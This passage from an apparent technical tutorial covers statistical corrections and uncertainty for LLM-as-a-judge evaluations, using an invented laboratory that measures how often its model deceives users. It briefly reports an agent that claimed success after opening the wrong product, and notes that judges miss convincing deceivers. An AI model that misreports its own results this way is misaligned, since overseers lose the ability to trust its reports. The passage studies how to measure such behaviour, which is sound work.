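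Suppose the laboratory obtains trusted human labels for 100 deceptive and 200 honest transcripts. The judge flags 80 of the deceptive ones and clears 190 of the honest ones, so its sensitivity is 0.80, its specificity is 0.95 and its J is 0.75. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/0.75, or 9.3%. On this estimate, about 75 of the 120 flags are correct and 45 are false alarms, while the judge has missed about 19 deceptive transcripts. The flagged rate is too high because the false alarms outnumber the misses. For this judge, the two kinds of error would cancel out at a true rate of 20%, and above that the flagged rate would be too low.

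The correction removes a bias but adds random error, because p, q₀ and q₁ are all estimates. They come from separate sets of transcripts, so their errors are independent and the law of propagation needs no covariance terms. The slopes of the corrected rate are 1/J with respect to p, (1 − θ)/J with respect to q₀, and −θ/J with respect to q₁. Squaring them and inserting the standard error of each share gives

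u(θ)² ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/J²,

where n is the number of judged transcripts, m₀ the number of labelled honest transcripts and m₁ the number of labelled deceptive ones. Everything is divided by J², so if J halves and the rest stays the same, the variance is four times as large.

With the laboratory's figures, the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points and a 95% interval of 4.7% to 14.0%, more than twice as wide as the uncorrected rate's interval of 10.0% to 14.0%. Uncertainty about the specificity accounts for 62% of the variance, the sampling of the 1,000 transcripts for 34%, and uncertainty about the sensitivity for 4%. Judging an unlimited number of transcripts would reduce the standard error only to 1.9 points, whereas adding 600 labelled honest transcripts would reduce it to 1.7.

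*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends a slightly different interval, calculated after adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count to improve coverage in small samples. For the laboratory, this interval is 4.2% to 13.8%. The paper's simulations used a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, 1,000 judged cases and 200 labelled ones. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, the corrected interval's coverage stayed close to 95%. The interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, except at the few rates where the judge's two kinds of error roughly cancelled.

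### False alarms and rare behaviour

In the laboratory's example, an error of one percentage point in the specificity shifts the corrected rate by 1.2 points, but the same error in the sensitivity shifts it by only 0.12. The specificity matters more because there are about ten honest transcripts for every deceptive one, so a small increase in the false-alarm rate produces many extra flags. If the specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 0.02/0.70, or 2.9%, and about 97 of the 120 flags would be false alarms. Lowering the sensitivity by twice as much, from 0.80 to 0.70, would raise the estimate only from 9.3% to 10.8%.

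A calibration set with 200 honest transcripts gives only a rough estimate of the judge's specificity. If the judge clears 190 of them, the 95% interval runs from about 91% to 97%, and over that range the corrected rate goes from 4.2% to 11.7%. The formula can also return a negative rate. A judge with a specificity of 0.90 should flag at least 10% of any large set, so if it flags 8%, either the shortfall is due to chance or the specificity estimate is wrong for these transcripts. The usual practice is to report a negative rate as zero, but a clearly negative result is a good reason to check the calibration.

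Since the two kinds of label are not equally useful, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests labelling a small pilot set first, then dividing the remaining labels between the two kinds according to the error rates measured on it. For the laboratory's 300 labels, the paper's rule gives about 235 honest and 65 deceptive transcripts. This split lowers the standard error only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.3 points.

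The laboratory could instead have skipped the judge and had humans label 300 transcripts drawn at random from the 1,000. The share they found deceptive would have had a standard error of about 1.7 points. The same paper gives the condition under which a judge with unlimited transcripts can beat the same number of human labels used alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must be at least 0.71 when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case, and at least about 0.86 when it is 9.3%. None of the seven judges that the researchers tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it.

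If anything, the comparison is too favorable to the judge, because deceptive transcripts are hard to find. At a rate of 9.3%, people would have to read about 1,070 random transcripts to find 100 deceptive ones. A laboratory that has 100 of them has probably found them some other way, and this can bias the correction. If staff found them by reading flagged transcripts, the cases the judge misses never entered the calibration set, and the measured sensitivity is too high. Staged or unusually blatant examples have a similar effect.

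### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a simple form of its refined version, PPI++, for yes-or-no labels:

estimate = labelled rate + λ × (flagged rate among unlabelled transcripts − flagged rate among labelled ones).

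The labelled rate is the share of human-labelled transcripts that are deceptive. The method needs the judge's flags on all of the evaluated model's own transcripts and human labels for a random sample of them. It doesn't need separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose people label a random 300 of the 1,000 transcripts and find that 24, or 8%, are deceptive. The judge flags 10% of these but 12.9% of the other 700, so the sample probably contains slightly too little deception, and the estimate should be higher than 8%. The factor λ determines how much higher. When unlabelled transcripts are plentiful, the λ that minimises the variance is about θ(1 − θ)J/[p(1 − p)], which is 0.60 with the laboratory's figures. Because only 70% of the transcripts are unlabelled, λ shrinks to 0.42, and the estimate is 8% + 0.42 × (12.9% − 10%), or 9.2%. Its standard error is about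 1.4 points, compared with 1.7 for the human labels alone.

The formula for λ also explains why a poor judge harms PPI++ less than the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The Rogan-Gladen estimator divides by J, so its errors grow without limit as J approaches zero. In PPI++, λ is proportional to J, so a judge that provides no information gets a weight of zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. If a judge has the same specificity of 0.95 but catches only a quarter of deceptive transcripts, J is 0.20. The standard error of the Rogan-Gladen estimate then rises from 2.4 to 8.3 points, while that of PPI++ rises from 1.4 to 1.6 points.

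How much a judge reduces variance depends not only on J but on the squared correlation between the judge's flags and the human labels, which for yes-or-no labels is θ(1 − θ)J²/[p(1 − p)]. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if this squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The laboratory's judge reaches 0.45. If its specificity were 0.90 and the true rate therefore 2.9%, the figure would be 0.13, even though J would still be 0.70.

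PPI++ fails if the labelled transcripts are not a random sample of those under evaluation. The laboratory's original calibration set is not a random sample, because it was designed to be one-third deceptive. Applying PPI++ to it would give an estimate of about 22%, since the method starts from the labelled rate of 33% and only partly corrects it. The Rogan-Gladen estimator doesn't need the proportion of deceptive transcripts to match, because it uses the calibration set only to measure how the judge classifies deceptive and honest transcripts. In a simulation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the true accuracy was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. The Rogan-Gladen estimate was unbiased across that range, while the PPI estimate was biased whenever the two accuracies differed.

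That result assumes the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets of data. If they are, an evaluator could measure them once and reuse them for every new model.

### Reusing error rates across models

Fiedler tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge saw each question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels, and therefore the true difference in accuracy between the models. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. For the shared version of the Rogan-Gladen correction, Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates only from Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one with no human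 labels yet.

In biology, Gemma 3 was really 0.048 (4.8 points) more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates, twice the labels | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
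| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared version | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |
| PPI++, twice the labels | +0.142 | +0.090 to +0.195 |

The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind when it was about five points ahead, and the interval excluded zero. The cause is that the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, with an interval for Gemma that included zero. When both models share the same error rates, the specificity cancels out of the difference, which leaves

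corrected difference = difference in flagged rates/J.

Here the judge "flags" an answer by accepting it. The corrected difference is −0.127/0.38, or about −0.33. As long as J is positive, a shared correction can't change the sign of the uncorrected difference. If the judge puts the wrong model ahead, the correction makes that model's lead bigger.

Part of the gap between the models may come from a mismatch between the judge's task and the true label. The judge assessed whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the label recorded only whether the answer matched the key. If a model often reached correct answers by poor reasoning, the judge's sensitivity would look low. The cause of the gap doesn't matter for the estimate, because the estimand was accuracy and the judge was a worse proxy for it with one model than with the other.

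PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and both of its intervals in the table miss the true value. All the methods used the same random split of the questions, so an unrepresentative calibration set may explain these errors. Fiedler concludes that every estimate deserves doubt when the judge is this poor.

The comparison in mathematics shows the risk of relying too much on diagnostics. J was between 0.40 and 0.67 for the two judges and two models, and it did not differ significantly between the models for either judge. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.003. Yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 0.089 with one judge and 0.057 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ estimated a difference within 0.01 of zero with both judges, and its intervals contained the true difference.

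### Why error rates fail to transfer

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, study the same problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions and tool calls known as a trajectory. They call the resulting error transport bias. Let q₁ and q₀ be the error rates from the calibration set, and let q₁′ and q₀′ be the judge's actual sensitivity and specificity on the new agent. The new agent's flagged rate is θq₁′ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀′). Inserting this into the Rogan-Gladen formula and subtracting θ gives

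bias = [θ(q₁′ − q₁) + (1 − θ)(q₀ − q₀′)]/J,

where J comes from the calibration set. Fiedler derives an equivalent expression. Labelling more transcripts from the old agent doesn't reduce this bias.

Suppose the laboratory measured its judge's specificity as 0.95 on an older model, but the new model writes vaguer answers, on which the specificity is 0.90. If the true rate of deception is 2.9%, the corrected estimate will be too high by 0.971 × 0.05/0.75, or 6.5 points, and the laboratory will report 9.4%.

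This can happen even if the judge has no information about which agent it is grading, as long as some trajectories are harder to judge than others and agents produce them in different proportions. For example, a judge might recognise 90% of successes in short trajectories and 50% in long ones. If three-quarters of the successes in the calibration set are short, its measured sensitivity is 0.80. For a new agent with three-quarters of its successes in long trajectories, the sensitivity is 0.60. If that agent's true success rate is 50% and the J measured on the calibration set is 0.75, the corrected rate would be 13 points too low, even though the judge treats each type of trajectory as before.

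Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't always reduce its errors. If its repeated verdicts on a trajectory are independent, a majority vote makes it more accurate on trajectories it usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong. This can widen the gap in accuracy between easy and hard trajectories.

To show how large the effect can be, Ameur and colleagues built a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. They gave the Rogan-Gladen correction the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration data, so the failure could not come from having too few labels. The estimated success rate for the worst-affected agent was still off by 0.245 on average. The intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and in 250 repetitions the correction never put all four agents in the right order. Because the researchers chose the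 conditions, the benchmark shows that the failure can be severe, but not how often it happens in real evaluations.

As evidence from real agents, Ameur and colleagues cite AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web-browsing trajectories that experts have labelled as successful or not. They quote an earlier analysis of its public data, in which the sensitivity of three judges fell from 0.84–0.88 on the shortest third of trajectories to 0.18–0.48 on the longest third. They did not rerun that analysis and present the figures only as motivation. The benchmark's original paper, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), gives sensitivity in its main results only for all lengths combined: about 0.72 for AER judges, 0.80–0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.78–0.86 for GPT-4o mini. These combined figures would fit a steep fall with length if most successful trajectories were short, but they don't confirm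 one, so the figures by length should be treated as unverified.

The original paper contains other evidence that judges' errors depend on the agent. On WebArena, one of the five sets of tasks, the experts judged GPT-4o successful on 42.3% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL on 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge put these rates at 50.0% and 52.6%, overstating GPT-4o's success by about 8 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 19. The judge's margin in favour of Qwen2.5-VL is small for a set of at most 100 tasks and could be due to chance. Still, a correction that used the same error rates for both agents could not have restored the experts' order.

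Lù and colleagues also describe how such errors arise. In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The Qwen2.5-VL agent opened a different product but wrote in its reasoning that it had chosen the right one, and the judge accepted this account. The judge will therefore wrongly accept more failures from an agent that often claims success when it has failed than from one that reports its failures. This is a particular problem for studies of deception, because the judge may miss the most convincing deceivers most often.

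*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested whether each automatic evaluator's error rates on AgentRewardBench are the same for all agents. At the 5% level, the tests rejected equal error rates for 9 of 15 evaluators, and for 5 after correction for multiple testing. Errors also varied with the task. On average, judges accepted 12.4% of failed trajectories if no other agent had solved the task, and 23% to 26% if at least one other agent had. The result about tasks is exploratory because the researchers added that analysis after fixing their original plan.

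One possible solution is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each type of trajectory, but this takes a lot of labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 types, defined by length, task family and number of tool calls. With 600 labels, the types that had at least five labels of each outcome covered only 21% of the new agent's trajectories, and the corrected success rate was off by 0.188 on average. Even with 4,800 labels, it was off by 0.077.

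### Randomly chosen audits

Ameur and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of the new agent's own trajectories by having people label them. Each trajectory has a known probability φ of being audited. The evaluator first uses the judge's flag and any other recorded information to predict how likely each trajectory is to be a success. For each audited trajectory, the evaluator then subtracts the prediction from the human label, divides the difference by φ, and adds the result to the prediction. The estimate is the average over all trajectories of these corrected values and the unchanged predictions for unaudited trajectories.

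With φ = 0.1, for example, each audited trajectory stands for ten, so the corrections from the audit cancel, on average, the errors in all the predictions. The method, augmented inverse-probability weighting, therefore gives an unbiased estimate even if the judge is bad or the predictions are wrong. Poor predictions only make the estimate less precise. The method requires the evaluator to predict each trajectory's outcome without using that trajectory's own human label. If every trajectory has the same chance of selection, the method is similar to PPI++.

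In the four-agent benchmark, audits kept the largest bias below 0.003 and raised coverage to about 94% or 95%. In the simulation with 48 types of trajectory, randomly auditing 12% of the new agent's trajectories reduced the average error to about 0.02, whatever the size of the calibration set.

An audit can select uncertain cases more often, since labels are most useful there. The best selection probability is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the predicted chance of the event. In the laboratory's example, a flagged transcript has a 62% chance of being deceptive and an unflagged one a 2% chance, so flagged transcripts are selected about 3.4 times as often. With 300 labels, the audit would cover roughly 94 of the 120 flagged transcripts and 206 of the 880 unflagged ones. The standard error would be 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 for an audit of the same size that selected all transcripts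 at the same rate. Every transcript must have some chance of selection, because a team that checks only flagged transcripts will remove the false alarms but never find the cases that the judge missed.

Evaluators should also fix the size of the audit in advance. Checking the interval repeatedly and stopping when it looks conclusive makes a misleading result more likely. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 simulated episodes, it contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. A method designed for continuous monitoring achieved 99.5%, but with wider intervals.

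The guarantee covers only agreement with the human labels. When a second AgentRewardBench annotator relabelled one agent's trajectories on WebArena, the two annotators agreed on success in 89.3% of cases. If only a few per cent of transcripts are deceptive, mistakenly labelling even a small share of the honest ones as deceptive would distort the estimated rate, even in a perfectly random audit.

### Choosing an estimator

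The choice depends first on how the laboratory obtained its trusted labels and then on J. The laboratory should report J with an interval. Fiedler treats a low J as a warning sign but sets no minimum.

| Trusted labels | Measured J | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of this model's transcripts | Clearly above 0 | PPI++, or the audit estimator if the chance of selection varied |
| Random sample of this model's transcripts | Close to 0 | The labelled rate, weighted if the chance of selection varied; PPI++ adds almost nothing |
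| Fixed numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts from this model | High, with a narrow interval | Rogan-Gladen |
| Fixed numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts from this model | Low or very uncertain | No corrected rate until there is a random sample |
| Another model's transcripts only | Any value | The flagged rate, described as such, with the range of corrected rates under plausible error rates |

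*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets a minimum of 15 items, which applies to human labels too. That is far too few for a rare behaviour. At a rate of 9.3%, 15 random transcripts would contain one or two deceptive ones. If labels are scarce, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose estimating the true rate and the judge's error rates together, while restricting the error rates to a range that the labelled data make plausible. This adds some bias but reduces random error. The gains are useful, but they don't replace more labels. The basic version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which makes the typical error less than 5% smaller. A version that also divides the cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

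If some types of transcript have no trusted labels, the evaluator can still give a range for the overall rate by letting the rate for those types be anything from 0% to 100%. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, 20% of an agent's trajectories had no trusted labels, and its overall success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the judge's error rates on short trajectories to all trajectories gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the range. Several judges can narrow the range without human labels, but only under assumptions about how their errors are related.

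Comparing two models requires trusted labels for outputs from both. The evaluator should also report the difference between the two values of J, with an interval. If that interval excludes zero, the evaluator can't justify using the same judge error rates for both models. Fiedler's mathematics example shows that using the same rates isn't necessarily safe even when the interval includes zero.

Because its 300 labelled transcripts include fixed numbers of deceptive and honest ones, the laboratory can't use PPI++ without labelling a new random sample. Its best available estimate is the Rogan-Gladen figure of 9.3%, with an interval of 4.7% to 14.0%, provided the judge makes mistakes on the new model's transcripts at the same rates as on the labelled ones.

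## Measuring the variation caused by prompts, judges and tasks

The laboratory's corrected rate of 9.3%, with its interval of 4.7% to 14.0%, comes from one judge following one set of instructions. Another judge, or the same judge with reworded instructions, would have given a somewhat different rate. The interval accounts for chance differences in the transcripts and the calibration set, but not for the choice of judge and wording.

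Messing's simulations showed that collecting more data makes this omission worse, because the interval narrows while the error from the choice of judge and wording stays the same size. Messing also measured the effect on Chatbot Arena data, using the average over three judges and five wordings as the true value. With one judge and one wording, the usual 95% interval had reasonable coverage at 100 matches, but its coverage fell to 78% at 2,000 matches.

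### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers faced the same problem with human examiners. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, addresses it in two steps. A generalizability study, or G-study, measures how much scores vary with each feature of the measurement, such as the item, the wording or the judge. A decision study, or D-study, uses those variances to predict the standard error of a planned design.

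The simplest G-study is a small pilot in which every judge labels every transcript under every wording. Some judges will flag more transcripts than others, which is judge variance. Some transcripts will attract flags from nearly every judge, which is transcript variance. And some judges will flag particular transcripts that the others clear, which is an interaction between transcript and judge. If these effects are independent, their variances add up. For an average over N transcripts, V wordings and M judges, a reduced version of the formula is

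u² = σ_T²/N + σ_W²/V + σ_J²/M + σ_TJ²/(N × M),

where the subscripts stand for transcripts, wordings, judges and the transcript-judge interaction. Only the transcript and interaction terms shrink as N grows. Messing's full formula has ten terms, including further interactions, the model's temperature (a setting that controls how random its output is) and repeated calls with identical settings. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, points out that one verdict per combination isn't enough to separate an interaction from random noise. In the reduced formula, σ_TJ² therefore includes both, unless the pilot repeats each verdict.

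Suppose a pilot on the laboratory's flagged rate gives variances, in squared percentage points, of 600 for transcripts, 1 for wordings, 9 for judges and 456 for the interaction. A judge variance of 9 means that a typical judge's flagged rate is about 3 points away from the average judge's. For the laboratory's original design, the formula gives a variance of 0.6 + 1 + 9 + 0.456, or about 11.1, so the standard error is 3.3 points. The usual formula gave 1.03 points because it includes only the transcript and interaction terms, 0.6 and 0.456.

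| Transcripts | Judges | Verdicts needed | Usual standard error | Projected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 333 | 3 | 999 | – | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | – | 2.2 |

All four designs use a single wording. Quadrupling the number of transcripts barely changes the projected standard error, but spreading the original 1,000 verdicts over three judges lowers it by a quarter. If judges and wordings vary according to a normal distribution, the usual interval would contain the average over all judges and wordings about 45% of the time with 1,000 transcripts and about 25% with 4,000.

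### Three judges on a safety benchmark

Messing applied the full method to AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons that tests whether a model's answers are safe across 12 hazard categories. MLCommons paid Messing's salary for this work. Four models each answered 36 prompts, leaving 141 answers after Messing dropped three refusals. Three language models then judged the answers.

The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and differences between answers within a category accounted for 20.8%. The interaction between answer and judge added 16.7%, and the interaction between wording and judge 12.4%. Wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. About 94% of the answers were safe, and most were clearly so. The judges disagreed mainly over borderline questions, such as whether a refusal was adequate.

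These percentages depend on the study's design as well as on the judges. In the laboratory's invented pilot, judge variance makes up 81% of the total with 1,000 transcripts but 44% with 100 transcripts and the same judges. An evaluator planning a different study therefore needs the variances themselves rather than their shares of the total.

In the safety data and a second application about political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. An interval that included the missing variance would be two to three times as wide. Messing then projected the standard error of 360 possible designs for the safety benchmark. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original design and bring only a further 5% reduction.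 At the original budget, using fewer items and more judges would reduce the standard error by just 9%, so most of the improvement requires a larger budget.

Three judges are enough to show that the choice among those three matters. Messing also repeated the analysis with each judge left out in turn, and the terms involving judges still accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance, so the result was not due to one unusual judge. If one judge's average is far from the others', the evaluator should recalibrate or remove that judge, but if the disagreement is concentrated on certain answers, someone should read those answers.

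Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges vary in general. Even if they were a random sample from a normally distributed population of judges, the 95% interval for the population's standard deviation would run from about half the observed value to more than six times it. For an observed standard deviation of 3 points, that is about 1.6 to 19 points. With ten judges and the same observed value, the interval would be about 2 to 5.5 points.

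Evaluators choose well-known models as judges, often from a handful of developers, so the judges aren't a random sample. Messing therefore treats them as a deliberately chosen panel, and the variation among them as a measure of how sensitive the result is to the design. The corrected interval still includes an allowance for new judges, which makes it too wide if the target is only the panel's own average. In simulations with that target, it contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time. Those simulations don't test whether the interval would also be right for judges outside the panel.

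Evaluators who vary a prompt's wording have to decide which variants ask the same question. Messing measured the effect of wording on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark with an answer key and therefore no judge. Across four wordings, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and terms involving wording explained 2.7% of the variance. Messing excluded a fifth wording because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were therefore cut off before they reached an answer. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable, but a small wording effect then partly reflects which wordings the evaluator accepts.

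### The same questions or similar ones

Evaluators must also choose whether to estimate accuracy on only the benchmark's questions or on a wider set of similar ones. Keller and colleagues call these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Suppose a model always solves 140 of a benchmark's 200 questions and never solves the other 60. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, with no random error. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain because another 200 questions might be easier or harder. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 64% to 76%.

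For most models, answers to the same question also vary from run to run. Asking each question several times reduces the error from this variation, but not the error from the choice of questions. According to NIST, the usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of similar questions) but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the questions in the set).

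Keller and colleagues' alternative is a generalized linear mixed model. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook gives a typical form:

log-odds of success = θ − β + γ.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), so without γ this is the curve from educational testing, with capability θ, difficulty β and a steepness of 1. The γ term accounts for a system being unusually good or bad at a particular question. A mixed model treats the difficulties as draws from a distribution and estimates how widely they spread. This spread determines how much a system's accuracy would change with a new set of questions. An evaluator can fit the model by maximum likelihood or as a hierarchical Bayesian model.

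Keller and colleagues tested the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as one about the distribution of difficulties, though the fitted model offers some ways to check them.

It also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, their results varied less between runs of the same question but more from question to question. The case for spending a fixed budget on new questions rather than repeated runs is therefore stronger for that task.

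Some agent leaderboards report only the variation between runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, bases its intervals on repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. For 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, those intervals did not overlap. Messing recalculated the intervals to include variation from the choice of tasks and of harness, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. The new intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

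### When more tasks stop helping

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks, mostly to find out how far their rankings can be trusted. A harness (they call it a scaffold) that helps every model equally doesn't change a ranking. The harm comes from harnesses that suit some models better than others. With σ_M² for lasting differences between models and σ_MA² for this model-scaffold interaction, the reliability of a ranking on one benchmark with unlimited tasks is

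σ_M²/(σ_M² + σ_MA²/n),

where n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal and the evaluator uses only one scaffold, reliability can't exceed 0.5, however many tasks there are. Two scaffolds raise the limit to 0.67.

On the benchmarks studied, adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would have increased the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. A leaderboard that is a good guide to which product to deploy can therefore be a poor guide to which model is more capable. For rankings meant to hold across many kinds of agent task, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

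The nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard have only two or three scaffolds each, so the estimates of scaffold variance have the same weakness as estimates from three judges. Hardy and colleagues partly compensate by also fitting a joint model to all nine benchmarks. The ceiling doesn't depend on those estimates, because it follows from the formula whenever models respond differently to scaffolds.

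Differences between judges matter to the laboratory even when they affect every model equally, because it wants to know how often its model deceives users. A uniformly strict judge inflates the estimate of that rate, even if it would rank several models correctly.

### When the set-up changes the conclusion

Variation between set-ups can also change the answer to a research question. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, using 18 language models and five to seven prompts per task. One task was to label sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, which a researcher might use to test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing positions than Labour ones. The team tested 2,361 such hypotheses with human labels and again with each set-up's labels.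 They counted a conclusion as wrong when the two tests disagreed about whether there was a significant difference or about its direction.

Averaged over set-ups, the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest ones about 50%. The average gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.

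Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the p-value is 0.049 with human labels and 0.051 with a model's, the conclusion counts as wrong although the data hardly differ. The false positive rate approached 70% when the human labels gave a p-value close to the 0.05 threshold, but errors were also common far from it, so borderline results explain only part of the problem. The models are of GPT-4o's generation, and newer judges may do better. Larger models made fewer errors in the study, but the improvement slowed. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to the 70-billion-parameter one lowered the error rate from 36.6% to 31.6%.

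Baumann and colleagues also counted how often at least one set-up gave a wrong answer. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one set-up produced a false positive. When there was a real difference, at least one set-up missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. High figures are to be expected with roughly a hundred set-ups to choose from. They show how easily a researcher could get a preferred result by trying many set-ups, while the 31% is closer to the risk for someone who picks a reasonable set-up and uses it once.

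Developers can exploit the same freedom on leaderboards. According to Messing, Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best score. If the variants are equally good, the best score will on average exceed their true level by about two standard deviations of the measurement noise. Messing projected how much this selection would raise the published score on a leaderboard that used language-model judges instead of human voters, at a typical number of matches per model. The gain would be 41 points on the leaderboard's Elo rating scale with one judge and one wording, and 7 points with three judges and five wordings.

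### The laboratory's wider interval

In the invented pilot, the standard deviation of flagged rates across combinations of judge and wording was √(9 + 1), or 3.2 points. Some of this spread comes from differences in sensitivity and specificity, which the laboratory can measure. It therefore also runs every combination on its 300 human-labelled transcripts, which requires no new labels, and uses each combination's error rates to correct its flagged rate.

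If the error rates on the labelled transcripts applied exactly to the new model's transcripts, the corrected rates would differ only by random error. The laboratory finds additional variation, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The pilot covered only some of the transcripts, so the reported rate still comes from the original judge and wording, and the full 2.0 points count as an additional standard error. Combining this with the earlier standard error of 2.37 points gives √(2.37² + 2.0²), or 3.1 points, which widens the interval from 4.7%–14.0% to 3.3%–15.4%.

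The wider interval allows for other judges and wordings like those in the pilot, but not for mistakes they all share. If every judge accepts the same kind of plausible lie, their rates can agree closely and all be too low. Stanford AIMS Lab compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not accurate. Three judges with the same error rates as the laboratory's judge could likewise all flag 12% of the transcripts, and only the human labels would show that this is too high.

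Averaging over judges can improve accuracy when their mistakes differ. On Chatbot Arena, Messing averaged scores over three judges and five wordings, which raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. Measuring this improvement required the human votes. Without trusted labels, the rate at which judges disagree still gives a lower bound on their error. If two judges give opposite verdicts on 10% of transcripts, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5%. The disagreement rate doesn't give an upper bound, because two judges that always agree could both be wrong about any share of the transcripts.

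## Carrying the uncertainty through to the final figure

A common mistake in multi-stage work is to feed one stage's estimate into the next as if it were data. The laboratory would make this mistake if it put its judge's measured sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 into the Rogan-Gladen formula and treated both as exact. The corrected rate of 9.3% would then have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points instead of 2.4, and an interval of 6.6% to 12.0% instead of 4.7% to 14.0%. The narrower interval would contain the true rate only about 74% of the time. With 10,000 transcripts and the same calibration set, this would fall to about 33%.

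### Generated regressors

Economists met this problem long before language models existed. They often need a variable that nobody can observe, such as the inflation rate that households expect. They estimate it with one statistical model, then use the estimate as an explanatory variable, or regressor, in another. Pagan (1984), in *Econometric Issues in the Analysis of Regressions with Generated Regressors*, gave the classic treatment. Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, pointed out that ignoring the sampling error in such a variable biases hypothesis tests even in large samples, and derived corrected standard errors. If the two stages use separate data and pass on a single number, the correction is simple:

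total variance = V₂ + D²V₁.

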